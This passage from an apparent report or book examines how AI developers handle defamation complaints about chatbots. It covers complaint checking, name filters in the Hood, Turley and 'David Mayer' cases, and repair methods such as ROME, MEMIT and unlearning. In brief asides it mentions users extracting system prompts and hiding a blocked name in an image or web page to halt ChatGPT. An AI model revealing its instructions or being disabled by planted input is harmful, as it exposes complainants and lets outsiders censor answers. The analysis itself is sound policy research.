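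A questionable notice isn't necessarily a wrong one, so 28% is an upper estimate of the share of bad notices in the sample. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices came from the Lumen archive and had mostly gone to Google, so they don't represent all copyright notices. This criticism is fair, and the sample is even less representative of libel complaints. The senders in the Google Search sample were mostly big entertainment companies pursuing obvious copies. A reviewer can usually see whether a web page contains a copy of a film, but can't tell whether a blog post's author is lying just by reading the post.

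### How sure a checker needs to be

Someone who checks complaints will sometimes hide a true statement and sometimes leave a false one up. How certain they should be before hiding a statement depends on which mistake is worse.

Let p be the probability that a statement is false, given everything the checker has found out. Let H be the harm from leaving a false statement available, and V the loss from blocking a true one. Leaving the statement alone has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × V. Blocking is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × V, which rearranges to:

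p > V / (H + V)

If H is nine times V, the checker should block a statement that is more than 10% likely to be false. If V is four times H, the checker should block it only if that probability exceeds 80%.

A false report that a dentist has lost her licence can ruin her practice, but a true one can keep patients away from somebody dangerous. The seriousness of an accusation therefore raises both H and V, and may leave the threshold unchanged. Whether people can get the information elsewhere matters more. If the dental regulator publishes a register of licences, patients lose less when a chatbot wrongly stays silent, so V falls and the checker can act on weaker evidence.

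Nobody can measure H and V precisely, and the complainant and the author will disagree about both. The rule is useful mainly because it separates disputes about facts, which evidence can settle, from disputes about what matters more. It gives the checker only two options, blocking or doing nothing, but adding a missing fact or saying who made the accusation often does less damage than either.

It is hard to estimate p because it depends on the mix of complaints as well as the checker's accuracy. In an invented case, a developer gets 1,000 complaints, 400 of them about statements that really are false. The checker upholds 90% of the valid complaints (360) and wrongly upholds 20% of the other 600 (120). The developer therefore suppresses 480 statements, a quarter of them by mistake, and rejects the other 40 valid complaints.

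Now suppose reputation firms learn about the process and begin sending complaints in bulk, and only 100 of the next 1,000 are valid. The same checker, working just as carefully, upholds 90 valid complaints and 180 invalid ones, so two thirds of the removals are mistaken. In the first batch, an upheld complaint was 75% likely to be valid, so under the rule suppression was worthwhile as long as V was less than three times H. In the second batch, the likelihood is 33%, so suppression is worthwhile only if V is less than half of H. A developer that measured its accuracy once, before the bulk complaints arrived, would not notice the change. It would have to keep re-examining a random sample of its decisions.

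### Where people complain to AI developers

The large developers accept complaints about what their systems tell people, though mostly through channels built for other purposes. Under OpenAI's privacy policy in 2025, people could request a correction if ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about them. OpenAI warned that it might not be technically able to make every correction, and offered to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's answers instead. On the request form, it asked for the prompts that had produced the information, along with screenshots. Anthropic's policy at the time was to make a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, but it also warned that this might fail. Meta, like OpenAI, used a form that asked for an example of an answer containing the person's data.

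Google accepted legal complaints about its Gemini chatbot through the same online tool it uses for search results and YouTube. Microsoft had a form for reporting concerns about Bing and its Copilot assistant, and xAI, which makes Grok, took requests about personal data through its privacy contacts. Google had the most established disclosure practice, since it already sent many removal requests to Lumen. The companies often revise these forms and policies, so anyone with a complaint should read the current version.

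Requests of this kind rest largely on data protection law, which a later section covers, so a privacy team's natural response is to remove the person's information. But someone like Lind wants people to be able to ask about her restaurant and get accurate answers. If the developer can't correct the sentence, removing her from the answers altogether would also remove everything true and favourable about her.

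Developers can't simply adopt the procedures for hosts. Under the British procedure and Horowitz's proposal, a host doesn't have to judge whether a statement is true, because its author has to answer for it. The copyright procedure settles disputes in a similar way. But a statement that a model has fabricated has no author, so the developer has no one but itself to forward the complaint to. If it treated silence as consent to removal, every complaint would succeed. A developer therefore has to look into the facts, at least briefly, which most of the providers in the Dutch test didn't do even when the answer was on the page.

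### A dentist's complaint, step by step

A patient of Hanna Berg, a fictional dentist, asks a chatbot whether Berg is any good, and it falsely answers that she has lost her licence. The patient cancels an appointment, then mentions the answer to the receptionist, who tells Berg.

Berg fills in the developer's form. A good form has fields for the question, the answer, the date, the product, and whether the chatbot was searching the web. It also has two fields taken from the British regulations, for what Berg thinks the statement means and exactly which part is wrong. She attaches a link to her entry in the regulator's register and says she wants the chatbot to stop making the statement. The patient's screenshot helps, but anyone can fake one. If the patient agrees to share the conversation itself, the developer can compare it with its own records.

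How carefully the developer checks Berg's identity should depend on what an impostor could achieve. A stranger who pretends to be Berg and gets the chatbot to stop falsely saying she lost her licence does no harm, so an email from the practice's address is enough. Demanding a passport would deter people with valid complaints and leave the developer with passport scans to protect. The developer should check more carefully if the complainant wants the system to stop discussing a person or to ignore a published article, because a rival or an enemy could misuse that. A firm that writes on Berg's behalf should show her signed authority, and the developer should confirm it with her directly, since some reputation firms' clients have said that somebody forged their signatures.

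Next, the developer's staff try to reproduce the answer. They ask the patient's question, then variations on it, with web search on and off. If the false statement appears in one answer out of 20, staff who try 20 times will miss it about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Failing to reproduce it is therefore a poor reason to close the case, particularly if the patient's conversation is in the developer's logs.

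The search for a source usually decides what happens next. Staff look at the pages that the system retrieved, search the web for the accusation, and check the register for other dentists called Hanna Berg. In this version of the story, they find no page saying that any Hanna Berg lost her licence, and the register shows hers as active, with no disciplinary history. The model fabricated the statement. Under the rule, p is close to 1 and V is close to zero, because the model would have had no basis for the statement even if it were true by chance.

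The developer may want to block the statement while it is still checking. A week's block prevents only a week's harm and withholds the truth for only a week, so H and V shrink together and the threshold stays roughly the same. The timing of the harm and the value matters more than the length of the block. Most of the harm may fall in the first week if Berg is about to sell her practice, but so may most of the value of the truth if patients are booking treatment with a dentist who really has lost her licence. An interim block should cover the claim about the licence rather than Berg's name, and it should expire on a fixed date so that somebody has to make a decision.

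If the statement is fabricated, staff can decide within a day or two. In their reply, they should tell Berg what they found, what they changed, whether the statement could come back, and how to appeal. If they wrote only that the company "has taken appropriate action", she would not know whether she needs to do anything else.

The patient and anyone else who received the answer still believe it. Under the Digital Services Act, an online marketplace that learns a trader has sold an illegal product must inform the people who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. A developer with conversation logs could do something similar for a serious falsehood. Some users would dislike the reminder that the company keeps their conversations, and searching everybody's chats for one dentist also raises privacy problems. A message shown inside the original conversation would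 be less intrusive.

If the developer rejects Berg's complaint, somebody other than the original checker should hear her appeal. The Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise such decisions, and that rule would suit developers well whether or not it applies to them. If Berg wins, there is no author who could appeal, because an AI model generated the statement.

Now suppose the staff do find a source, a former patient's blog that says the regulator withdrew Berg's licence. The chatbot repeated this and linked to the blog. Intake and reproduction go much as before, but the identity check must be stricter, because the developer might end up ignoring somebody else's writing. The source search must also go further, because the register shows only that Berg has a licence today, not that she has always had one. If the regulator suspended her six years ago and later cleared her to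 practise again, the blogger's claim has some basis, and the chatbot should report both the suspension and the reinstatement.

If the regulator confirms that it never took any action against Berg, the blog is wrong on a point that anyone can check, and the developer can stop the system from repeating it. But the blog stays online, and other companies' systems may retrieve the same page, so Berg should still write to the blogger or the host to ask for a correction.

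Claims that no register covers are harder to check. Suppose the blogger writes that Berg frightened a child during treatment. Berg denies it, and only she, the blogger and the child were in the room. The developer could follow part of the British procedure by sending the complaint to the blogger and allowing a few days for a reply. It shouldn't adopt the rule that silence means removal, because ignoring an unexpected email from a technology company doesn't amount to admitting that the claim is false. Unless the blogger or Berg supplies new information, p stays in the middle and the decision depends on V and H. The chatbot might leave the story out when someone asks for Berg's opening hours, but include it when someone asks what patients say about her, attributing it to a single blog and noting her denial. An author whose page the system now ignores should be able to find out and appeal, just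 as Berg can.

### Powerful complainants

A channel that works for Berg will also attract politicians and companies who want accurate information removed. The Oxford researchers warned that a powerful individual might use the threat of defamation liability to get a careless provider to remove material. Chatbots could make the problem worse, because a reporter notices and can complain when a newspaper deletes an article, but neither the reporter nor the readers are likely to find out when a chatbot stops mentioning it.

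Blocking a fabricated statement hides no true information, so a minister can misuse this part of the channel only by persuading the developer that a true, sourced statement is fabricated. Preventing this depends largely on how thoroughly the developer searches for a source. A quick search in one language could miss a court report in another, and a wealthy complainant may already have used a false copyright notice to get the best article removed from search results.

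The objection is much stronger for relayed statements, where a subtle complaint is more dangerous than an outright lie. Suppose a chatbot correctly states that prosecutors investigated the minister for bribery, and he complains that this is false because no court ever convicted him. He may be right that no court did, but that doesn't contradict the statement. The trick is easier to see if the form makes him quote the words he objects to and say which of them are wrong. If prosecutors brought no charges, the right response is to add that fact.

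Horowitz suggested stricter notice rules for public figures, since libel law is already stricter with them. An AI developer could require a public official or large company to produce evidence from a source the complainant doesn't control, such as a court or an independent regulator. The decision rule supports this, because voters and customers lose more when a true statement about an official or company disappears. The stricter rule is harder on minor public figures, such as a town councillor who is the victim of a fabricated scandal, but it needn't apply to fabricated scandals, because they have no source.

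Developers can also track who complains. Husovec notes that the Digital Services Act sometimes requires platforms to act against people who abuse the notice system. A firm that has sent 40 false complaints shouldn't get the same quick hearing as a dentist who has sent one. Tracking won't stop a firm that invents a new name for each complaint, as Eliminalia's staff did.

If the developer keeps proper records, outsiders can catch some of what it misses. A useful log would contain the complaint, the answers staff reproduced, the sources they checked, who made the decision and why, and the result of any appeal. A public archive of AI complaints, similar to the archive Volokh used to find fraudulent court orders, would let a journalist see if a company had asked five developers to stop mentioning the same investigation.

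Publishing a complaint in full would repeat the accusation against someone like Berg, and another system might retrieve the page. Developers could publish complaints from public officials and companies with their names. For complaints from private people, they could replace the name and the accusation with a category such as "professional misconduct". Accredited researchers could see the complete files. There would still be some disputes about who counts as a private person, much as in *Gertz*.

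Statistics are less sensitive. The Digital Services Act makes all but the smallest hosts report each year how many notices they received by type, how they acted on them, how long they usually took, and how often they reversed a decision on appeal. For AI complaints, separate figures for fabricated and relayed statements would help. If a developer upheld nearly every complaint about relayed statements, that would suggest it was checking them about as carelessly as the Dutch providers did in 2004.

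Even good statistics include only the mistakes that somebody contests. A developer could find more mistakes by repeating the Dutch experiment on itself. It would hire testers to complain about some statements that are true and well sourced and others that the testers know are false, then publish how many of each its staff got wrong. The staff wouldn't know which complaints were tests, so they would have to check all of them.

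## Suppressing answers about a named person

Once a developer has confirmed a complaint, it can usually block the false statement faster than it can repair the system, because suppression doesn't change what the model has learned about the person. Suppression methods differ mainly in how much other output they also block.

### Declines, instructions and classifiers

The mildest method is to train the model to decline to make accusations it has no support for. The developer collects questions such as "What crime did Maria Lind commit?", pairs them with answers saying that the model knows of no such crime, and trains the model until it gives similar answers about other names. Nobody has to list the people who need protection, so the method can help someone who has never heard about the false statement.

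After such training, the model may still invent an answer about a name it recognises, or it may decline to mention a real fraud conviction that a user has good reason to check. Training a model to avoid particular people altogether is worse, and Binns and Edwards warn that it would seriously reduce the model's usefulness.

Developers' published rules cover this only in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec, as reorganised in October 2026, includes honesty and harm minimisation among its five main values. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly gives reasons for behaving in certain ways and sets firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Both rely heavily on the model's judgment, including when a user asks whether somebody has committed a crime.

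A developer can change a model's instructions more quickly than it can retrain the model. The system adds these instructions, called a system prompt, to every user's question. Binns and Edwards suggest that the prompt could tell the model to avoid anything defamatory, or could list people the model shouldn't mention. The first instruction works only if the model can recognise that its own statement is false, which it failed to do when it produced the defamatory answer. A list is more precise, but it grows with every complaint. If each name takes up four word fragments, 10,000 names would add 40,000 fragments to every question. Users also sometimes get a system to reveal its instructions, which would include the name of everyone who had complained.

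A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories, could check each draft answer and flag any that accuses a named person of a crime or misconduct. The system could then withhold the answer or produce another. Binns and Edwards describe a version that checks the user's question instead. If the question seems likely to elicit personal information, the system warns the user or rewords the question.

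False accusations are hard to block selectively because they read just like true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 answers in a day accuse a named person of something and that 200 of the accusations are false. A classifier that catches 95% of all accusations would block 190 false ones and 9,310 true ones. A better classifier would compare each answer with the pages the system had retrieved. If it blocked 90% of the false accusations and only 5% of the true ones, it would block 180 false and 490 true, so nearly three quarters of the blocked accusations would still be true. It would also tend to miss false accusations that the system had repeated accurately from those pages. When a classifier flags an answer, it is therefore better to search for a source than to block the answer, though searching makes the answer slower.

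A name filter is a rule outside the model that cuts off any answer containing a listed name, whether the answer makes a false accusation or is harmless. Some filters match only the exact name, while others try to catch different ways of referring to the person. Binns and Edwards expect both kinds to block too much and too little. OpenAI apparently responded to Alexander Hanff's erasure request by putting such a filter on his name. Hanff objected that this didn't erase his data.

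### Brian Hood's letter to OpenAI

In 2005, Brian Hood was the chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials to win banknote printing contracts, and he reported it. Prosecutors never charged him, and a court later commended his courage.

By early 2023, Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne, and members of the public told him that ChatGPT was describing him as one of the culprits. The answers included the false claim that he had gone to prison. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that they were a "weird cocktail" of fact and fiction. He said they ran to five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct about names, dates and places.

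On 21 March 2023, Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a letter giving it 28 days to fix the errors or face a possible defamation lawsuit, according to ThePrint's *Australian mayor readies world’s 1st defamation case against OpenAI over ChatGPT content*. Hood recalled that it was hard even to work out which company to write to. OpenAI ignored the letter at first. After several reminders, it sent a reply he considered aggressive, which relied on a small disclaimer on its website about ChatGPT's accuracy.

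Hood also took his story to the press. OpenAI then corrected his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error message when someone asked about his past. The exact date is unclear. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) puts the resolution in April 2023, within the 28 days. If both that date and Hood's account are right, the reminders, the hostile reply and the agreement all came within four weeks.

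Accounts of how the dispute ended also differ. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported that OpenAI had settled a lawsuit, and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed that OpenAI had agreed to remove the false content. But Gizmodo Australia quoted Hood as telling The Sydney Morning Herald, "I did not launch court action." Most likely, Hood and OpenAI reached an agreement without a lawsuit.

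Hood wanted to bring a test case but couldn't afford the tens of thousands of dollars it would cost. His lawyer had suggested a claim of more than A$200,000, but the sum would depend partly on how many people had read the false statement, which Hood didn't know. OpenAI's changes limited the damage to his reputation and therefore the compensation he could expect. Derek Wilding adds in *Test case tanks* that the publicity partly repaired Hood's reputation. An error message could not have repaired it, because it doesn't show that he was the whistleblower.

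About a month after Hood threatened to sue, a reader told the technology blog Techdirt that ChatGPT failed when his name came up. It still did in December 2024, when Ars Technica tested it. By Hood's account, OpenAI had corrected the newer version long before then, so the filter was probably blocking an accurate description of how he exposed the bribery.

### The discovery of "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how ChatGPT would start an answer, delete it partway through and display the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Users went looking for other names with the same effect and found five:

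- Brian Hood.
- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that never existed.
- Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had explained online how to use European law to have one's data deleted from ChatGPT.
- Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who had neither threatened to sue nor asked OpenAI to block his name.
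- David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, whose inclusion nobody could explain.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it fixed the problem. This explanation did not cover the other five names, and OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about them.

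Ars Technica inferred from Hood's case that the other names were probably on the list because of complaints about false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this speculation. The inference is reasonable for Turley, who had written publicly about the false accusation, but it has little support for Zittrain or Faber. OpenAI also did not block everyone with a legal grievance. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI in 2023 over a false statement, and ChatGPT produced his name normally.

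Nobody established which David Mayer the tool had flagged, if it was any particular one. People online settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who said he had made no request. Another candidate was a theatre historian who died in 2023. Officials had once confused him with a Chechen militant who used the same name.

Entrepreneur reported that the other five names still produced errors after OpenAI fixed "David Mayer". In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Turley and got the same error message each time. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, so that test can't show whether the filter still operates in late 2026.

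### Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio

Withdrawing a product is the bluntest method, because users lose everything the product could do. In 2025, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Gemma is a family of small models that other companies can build into their own software.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google that Gemma had falsely said she was accused of sexual misconduct. According to a TechCrunch article reproduced in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), the answer's links to supposed news reports led to error pages and unrelated stories. She asked Google to "remove the defamatory material from Gemma", as one might ask a host to delete a post, but Google had no stored article to delete.

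Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. It said that people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions, and that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API. The public was therefore less likely to see the accusation on Google's own site, but another company's product built on Gemma could still generate it.

In a second letter that November, Blackburn reported that Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that the harm came from Google's choices and was not inherent in the technology, and she told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. One good answer is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion about the cause, since Gemini also produces false statements. Her objection to Google's distinction between consumer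 products and developer tools is stronger, because people who weren't developers were evidently using Gemma.

### Who bears the cost

A name filter costs its developer very little. Techdirt says it may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but that it is neither sustainable nor scalable. Most of the harm falls on users and on the people whose names are blocked.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a month that mention a Hanna Berg. Of these, 600 are about the fictional dentist, and 30 of those 600 contain the false claim about her licence. A filter on the claim would ideally remove only those 30 answers, while a filter on the name would remove all 1,000. The other 970 may be accurate and useful, and 400 of them are about other people.

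Namesakes may not know why the system fails for them. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. A filter on "Maria Lind" would protect the restaurant owner from the false tax fraud story, but it would also hide the other Maria Lind's real conviction. Binns told The Wall Street Journal that developers need some way to distinguish people who share a name. After OpenAI's fix, ChatGPT handled "David Mayer" more sensibly, saying that the name could refer to several people and asking for more context. This works only if the model then keeps the facts about each person separate, which Microsoft's Bing failed to do with the two people named Battle.

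A filter also blocks questions that don't mention the person if the answer would. Zittrain wrote *The Future of the Internet*, and anyone who asked ChatGPT who wrote it would presumably have received an error. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard, which he directs, quotes him comparing the effect to Windows' "blue screen of death".

Other people can trigger the filter deliberately. The engineer Riley Goodside hid the name "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it. ChatGPT probably couldn't read Ars Technica's own article about the filter, since it listed the names.

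A chatbot's unexplained refusal to discuss someone can attract more interest than its answer would have. Binns and Edwards mention the "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something makes it better known. Few people had wondered about David Mayer before ChatGPT stopped producing the name, and afterwards strangers were debating which David Mayer had something to hide. Such curiosity is particularly unwelcome to someone like Turley, who was falsely accused.

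Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objects that OpenAI removed him from ChatGPT's answers instead of correcting the false accusation, as he had expected. He says the company never contacted him. He asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, and says American law has no established precedent for one. Such a right would be hard to define, since a developer can't be required to include everyone. A narrower rule that developers should ask people before suppressing answers about them would meet much of his complaint. Some people would gladly accept, but an author or a mayor may prefer to remain in the answers despite a small risk of error.

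Filtering a name also leaves the error in the model. The filter on ChatGPT did not affect OpenAI's API, so products built on the same models could still produce the false statements. It did not affect other companies' systems either. The Washington Post found that Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had repeated the false accusation against Turley. If OpenAI removed a filter without repairing the model, the accusation could reappear in ChatGPT too.

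### Compared with delisting and burying

After a search engine delists one page about Lind, people who search for her can still find her restaurant's website and its reviews. A name filter, by contrast, blocks every answer about her. However, unlike blocking a fabricated statement, delisting always makes someone's writing harder to find.

A determined reader can still find a web page buried on the third page of search results. A chatbot's user usually sees a single answer, with no lower-ranked results to look through if the system leaves something out.

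A name filter is at least easy to notice. Reddit users found six blocked names within days because the error message was so strange. A model that smoothly declined to discuss a minister's bribery case, or answered without mentioning it, would attract much less attention. Quiet methods are therefore better for someone like Turley, but also more useful to a powerful person with something to hide. A short notice that the system is withholding an answer because of a disputed statement would be a reasonable compromise, provided it doesn't repeat the accusation.

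### Suppression as a stopgap

Speed is the best argument for suppression. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers a day about Berg, and one in 20 falsely reports that she has lost her licence. If a lasting repair takes two weeks, 70 more people will read the false claim. If staff can block answers about her within a day, about five will. Berg can't easily undo the harm later, because she doesn't know who read the claim.

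Blocking the specific claim is the better choice in Berg's case, but it may miss some versions of the claim. If the accusation is very serious and keeps returning in new forms, a name filter may be justified for a few days, especially if the person agrees and the name is rare. The argument for a filter is much weaker when the name is common, as with David Mayer.

Once a name filter is in place, the complaints stop and the developer has little reason to return to the problem, which is an argument for limiting filters to days or weeks. ChatGPT was still failing on Hood's name about 20 months after his lawyers' letter. Turley thinks executives may not be motivated to fix such gaps while they face no liability. An expiry date, like the one on Berg's interim block, would prompt somebody to test whether the model still makes the false statement.

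## Correcting what a model says

A block on the false claim that Hanna Berg, the fictional dentist, has lost her licence stops a chatbot from repeating it, but doesn't make the chatbot answer correctly that she is licensed. For that, somebody has to change what the system reads or what the model has learned. A repair is possible in five places (the times are rough estimates):

| Where | Who controls it | Time | What it can break |
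|---|---|---|---|
| The web page the system reads | Its author or host | Minutes to edit, then days or weeks until systems pick up the change | Accurate text, if the "correction" is wrong |
| The retrieval index, and the way it matches pages to people | The developer or its search supplier | Hours for one page, months for better matching | Can hide a true page or treat one person as two |
| A stored correction that the model gets while it answers | The developer | Hours to days | Answers about namesakes, and it can go out of date |
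| The model's weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy of an open model | Hours for the change, weeks with testing | Unrelated facts |
| The next training run | The developer | Months | Earlier repairs to the old model |

### Pages, indexes and stored corrections

If a blog falsely reports that the regulator withdrew Berg's licence, the best fix is to correct the blog, which helps its readers as well as every AI system that retrieves the page. A small edit can also help when a system merges two people whose pages are both accurate. Maria Lind, the hypothetical restaurant owner, could state on her website that she isn't the Maria Lind whom a court convicted of fraud, though this would raise the subject with diners who had never heard of it. Adding her middle name and the year she opened the restaurant would be more discreet, and might be enough for a system to tell the two women apart.

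A corrected page may take a while to affect the answers, because systems often work from stored copies. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing information from AI systems, points out that a deleted item can survive in search indexes, in caches (temporary copies) and in the long-term memories that some assistants keep for their users. If a patient's assistant saved a note that Berg had lost her licence, it could repeat the accusation even after the blogger has corrected the page and the developer has refreshed the index.

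For merged answers, the developer can improve how the system matches pages to people. It could extract details such as age, town and occupation from each page, group the pages that seem to describe one person, and label the groups before the model reads them. When there isn't enough detail to decide, the system should keep the groups apart and tell the user that several people share the name. Splitting pages too readily also causes errors, because a man's real conviction may be left out of answers about him if the system assigns the court report to a namesake who doesn't exist. Binns and Edwards warn that even with the right pages, a model may fall back on what it learned in training.

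A stored correction is a short entry that the developer keeps outside the model. When somebody asks about Berg's professional record, the system looks up her entry and adds it to the prompt. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how well a small model uses a fact supplied this way. They invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold, and asked the model questions about them. With the fact in the prompt, the model got 91% of the answers right, compared with 4% without it. The grading was lenient, since an answer could pass by stating the fact without quite answering the question. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retrieval-based methods held up after both a single correction and a long series of them.

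The system should look up only the correction it needs. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that methods that list in the prompt what the model should forget became almost useless as the list grew. The tests concerned forgetting, so they are only indirect evidence about corrections, but a developer has little reason to give the model 10,000 corrections when one is relevant.

If the entry says that Berg has not lost her licence, the chatbot may add this when a patient asks for her opening hours, introducing an accusation the patient had never heard. A better entry would state that the register lists this Hanna Berg, of this practice, as licensed, and give the date on which staff checked. The system would use it only for questions about her record. The date is important because the entry would become false if the regulator suspended her next year.

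### How editing changes a stored association

Changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can help people whom a stored correction doesn't reach, such as users of another company's product built on the same model. If a company has already downloaded an open model, its users benefit only if the company installs the new version.

Much of the work on editing individual facts goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues, who first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name, so that the model often failed to give the right answer. They kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to see which ones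 brought the right answer back.

Averaged over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in the 15th layer, at the last fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that certain parts of the middle layers act like a lookup table. The input is a list of numbers representing the subject, called the key k. Multiplying the layer's weight matrix W by k gives the value v, a list of numbers representing what the model associates with the subject.

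Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps:

- Compute the key k by averaging the model's internal state over short texts that end with the subject's name.
- Search for a value v that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject.
- Change the matrix so that k now produces v.

The last step has an exact formula:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

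The term v − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer currently gives. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally handles and limits the edit's effect on them. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v.

In the original tests, ROME inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL. It succeeded on 100% of the target statements and 96.4% of rephrased ones. The model still preferred the right answer in 75.4% of tests on similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit. The scoring was lenient, because an edit only had to make the model rate the new answer as more likely than the old one. ROME also changed only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change how it answers when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark.

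Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It collects the new keys in a matrix K and the gaps between wanted and current values in a matrix R, and changes the weights by

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here C weights the model's existing associations in the calculation so that the new facts don't simply overwrite them. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, starting with the lowest because each change affects the layers above it. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 96.7% on the target facts and 89.7% on paraphrases. It scored 26.6% on unrelated facts, almost the same as before the edits. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model scored 21.0% on the target facts and under 1% on unrelated ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and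 Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also damaged the model's knowledge of other facts when researchers made the edits one by one, as a developer would if complaints arrived over several months.

These methods are awkward to use against defamation for two reasons. First, they replace one answer with another, which suits an error such as a wrong employer. But if the error is an invented fraud conviction for Lind, there is no true conviction to replace it with, so the editor has to insert something like "no crime". Second, the key comes from the name, and the restaurant owner and the convicted woman are both called Maria Lind. An edit would probably change the model's output about both women.

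### What later tests of editing found

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on real questions that models had got wrong. Earlier research had reported success rates of around 96%, but the paper found a rate of 38.5% for one widely used open model. On rephrased questions, the average success rate across three models was 35.1%.

The older tests gave the models too much help. As a model wrote its answer, the testers fed it the correct words so far and asked only for the next one, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When the model had to end the answer itself, it often gave the right answer and then added nonsense or a new error. A chatbot that wrote "Hanna Berg is licensed" and then invented a suspension could have passed the older test. *Generalizable Lifelong Model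 Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) still warned that supplying the correct words makes an edit look more usable than it is.

A string of edits did far more damage than a single one. After 1,000 edits in a row, the six methods in Yang and colleagues' tests averaged 9.3% on the target facts. One method, a form of ordinary further training, reached 40.5% but damaged most answers to unrelated questions. The other five averaged about 3%. One of them left unrelated answers untouched but almost never made the correction. Binns and Edwards mention that Google handled about three million requests to delist search results in the first five years of Europe's right to be forgotten. If a developer received a thousandth as many correction requests, it would have 3,000 edits to make.

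O'Neill and colleagues found that the way a developer trains facts into a model's weights strongly affects whether the model can recall them after later training. They trained the same small model on 20 invented facts in turn, then asked about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training repeated each fact as a plain statement, and 46% when it included paraphrases, questions and consequences. The difference came from how the researchers trained the later facts, not the one they were testing. A correction about Berg could therefore fail because the developer trained the next complainant's correction only as a repeated plain statement.

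Corrections also have to last through fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to adapt a model to new tasks. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this in 254 combinations of models, editing methods and settings. In one combination, an open model called Llama 2 gave the new answer for 93.23% of 1,000 edited facts before fine-tuning. A light form of fine-tuning on unrelated questions cut this to 50.45%, and full fine-tuning cut it to 24.36%. Some other edits were barely affected. When GPT-J was edited with a method called MEMIT, full fine-tuning lowered its rate only from 99.10% to 98.74%. Developers can't tell in advance how well their corrections will last, so they have to test them again after each round of training.

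*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions and found that many still gave the inserted answer, even though the negation made it wrong. The edits had apparently tied the answer to the subject regardless of the question. A tester checking a correction about Lind should therefore ask both whether a court convicted her and whether it is untrue that a court convicted her.

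Nearly all these experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that edits were somewhat more robust in larger models, so these results may understate how well edits work in the largest ones. The results are still a good reason to prefer a stored correction when the developer controls the product.

### What unlearning can and can't remove

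Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without training it again from scratch. The ideal result is easy to define. If D is all the training data and F is the part to forget, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained only on D without F. Checking this would require the expensive retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid, so most methods aim for something looser. In simplified notation, Xu and colleagues, the authors of the unlearning survey, describe it as a search for weights w that make this total small:

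J(w) = a·Forget(w) + b·Retain(w) + c·Distance(w, w₀)

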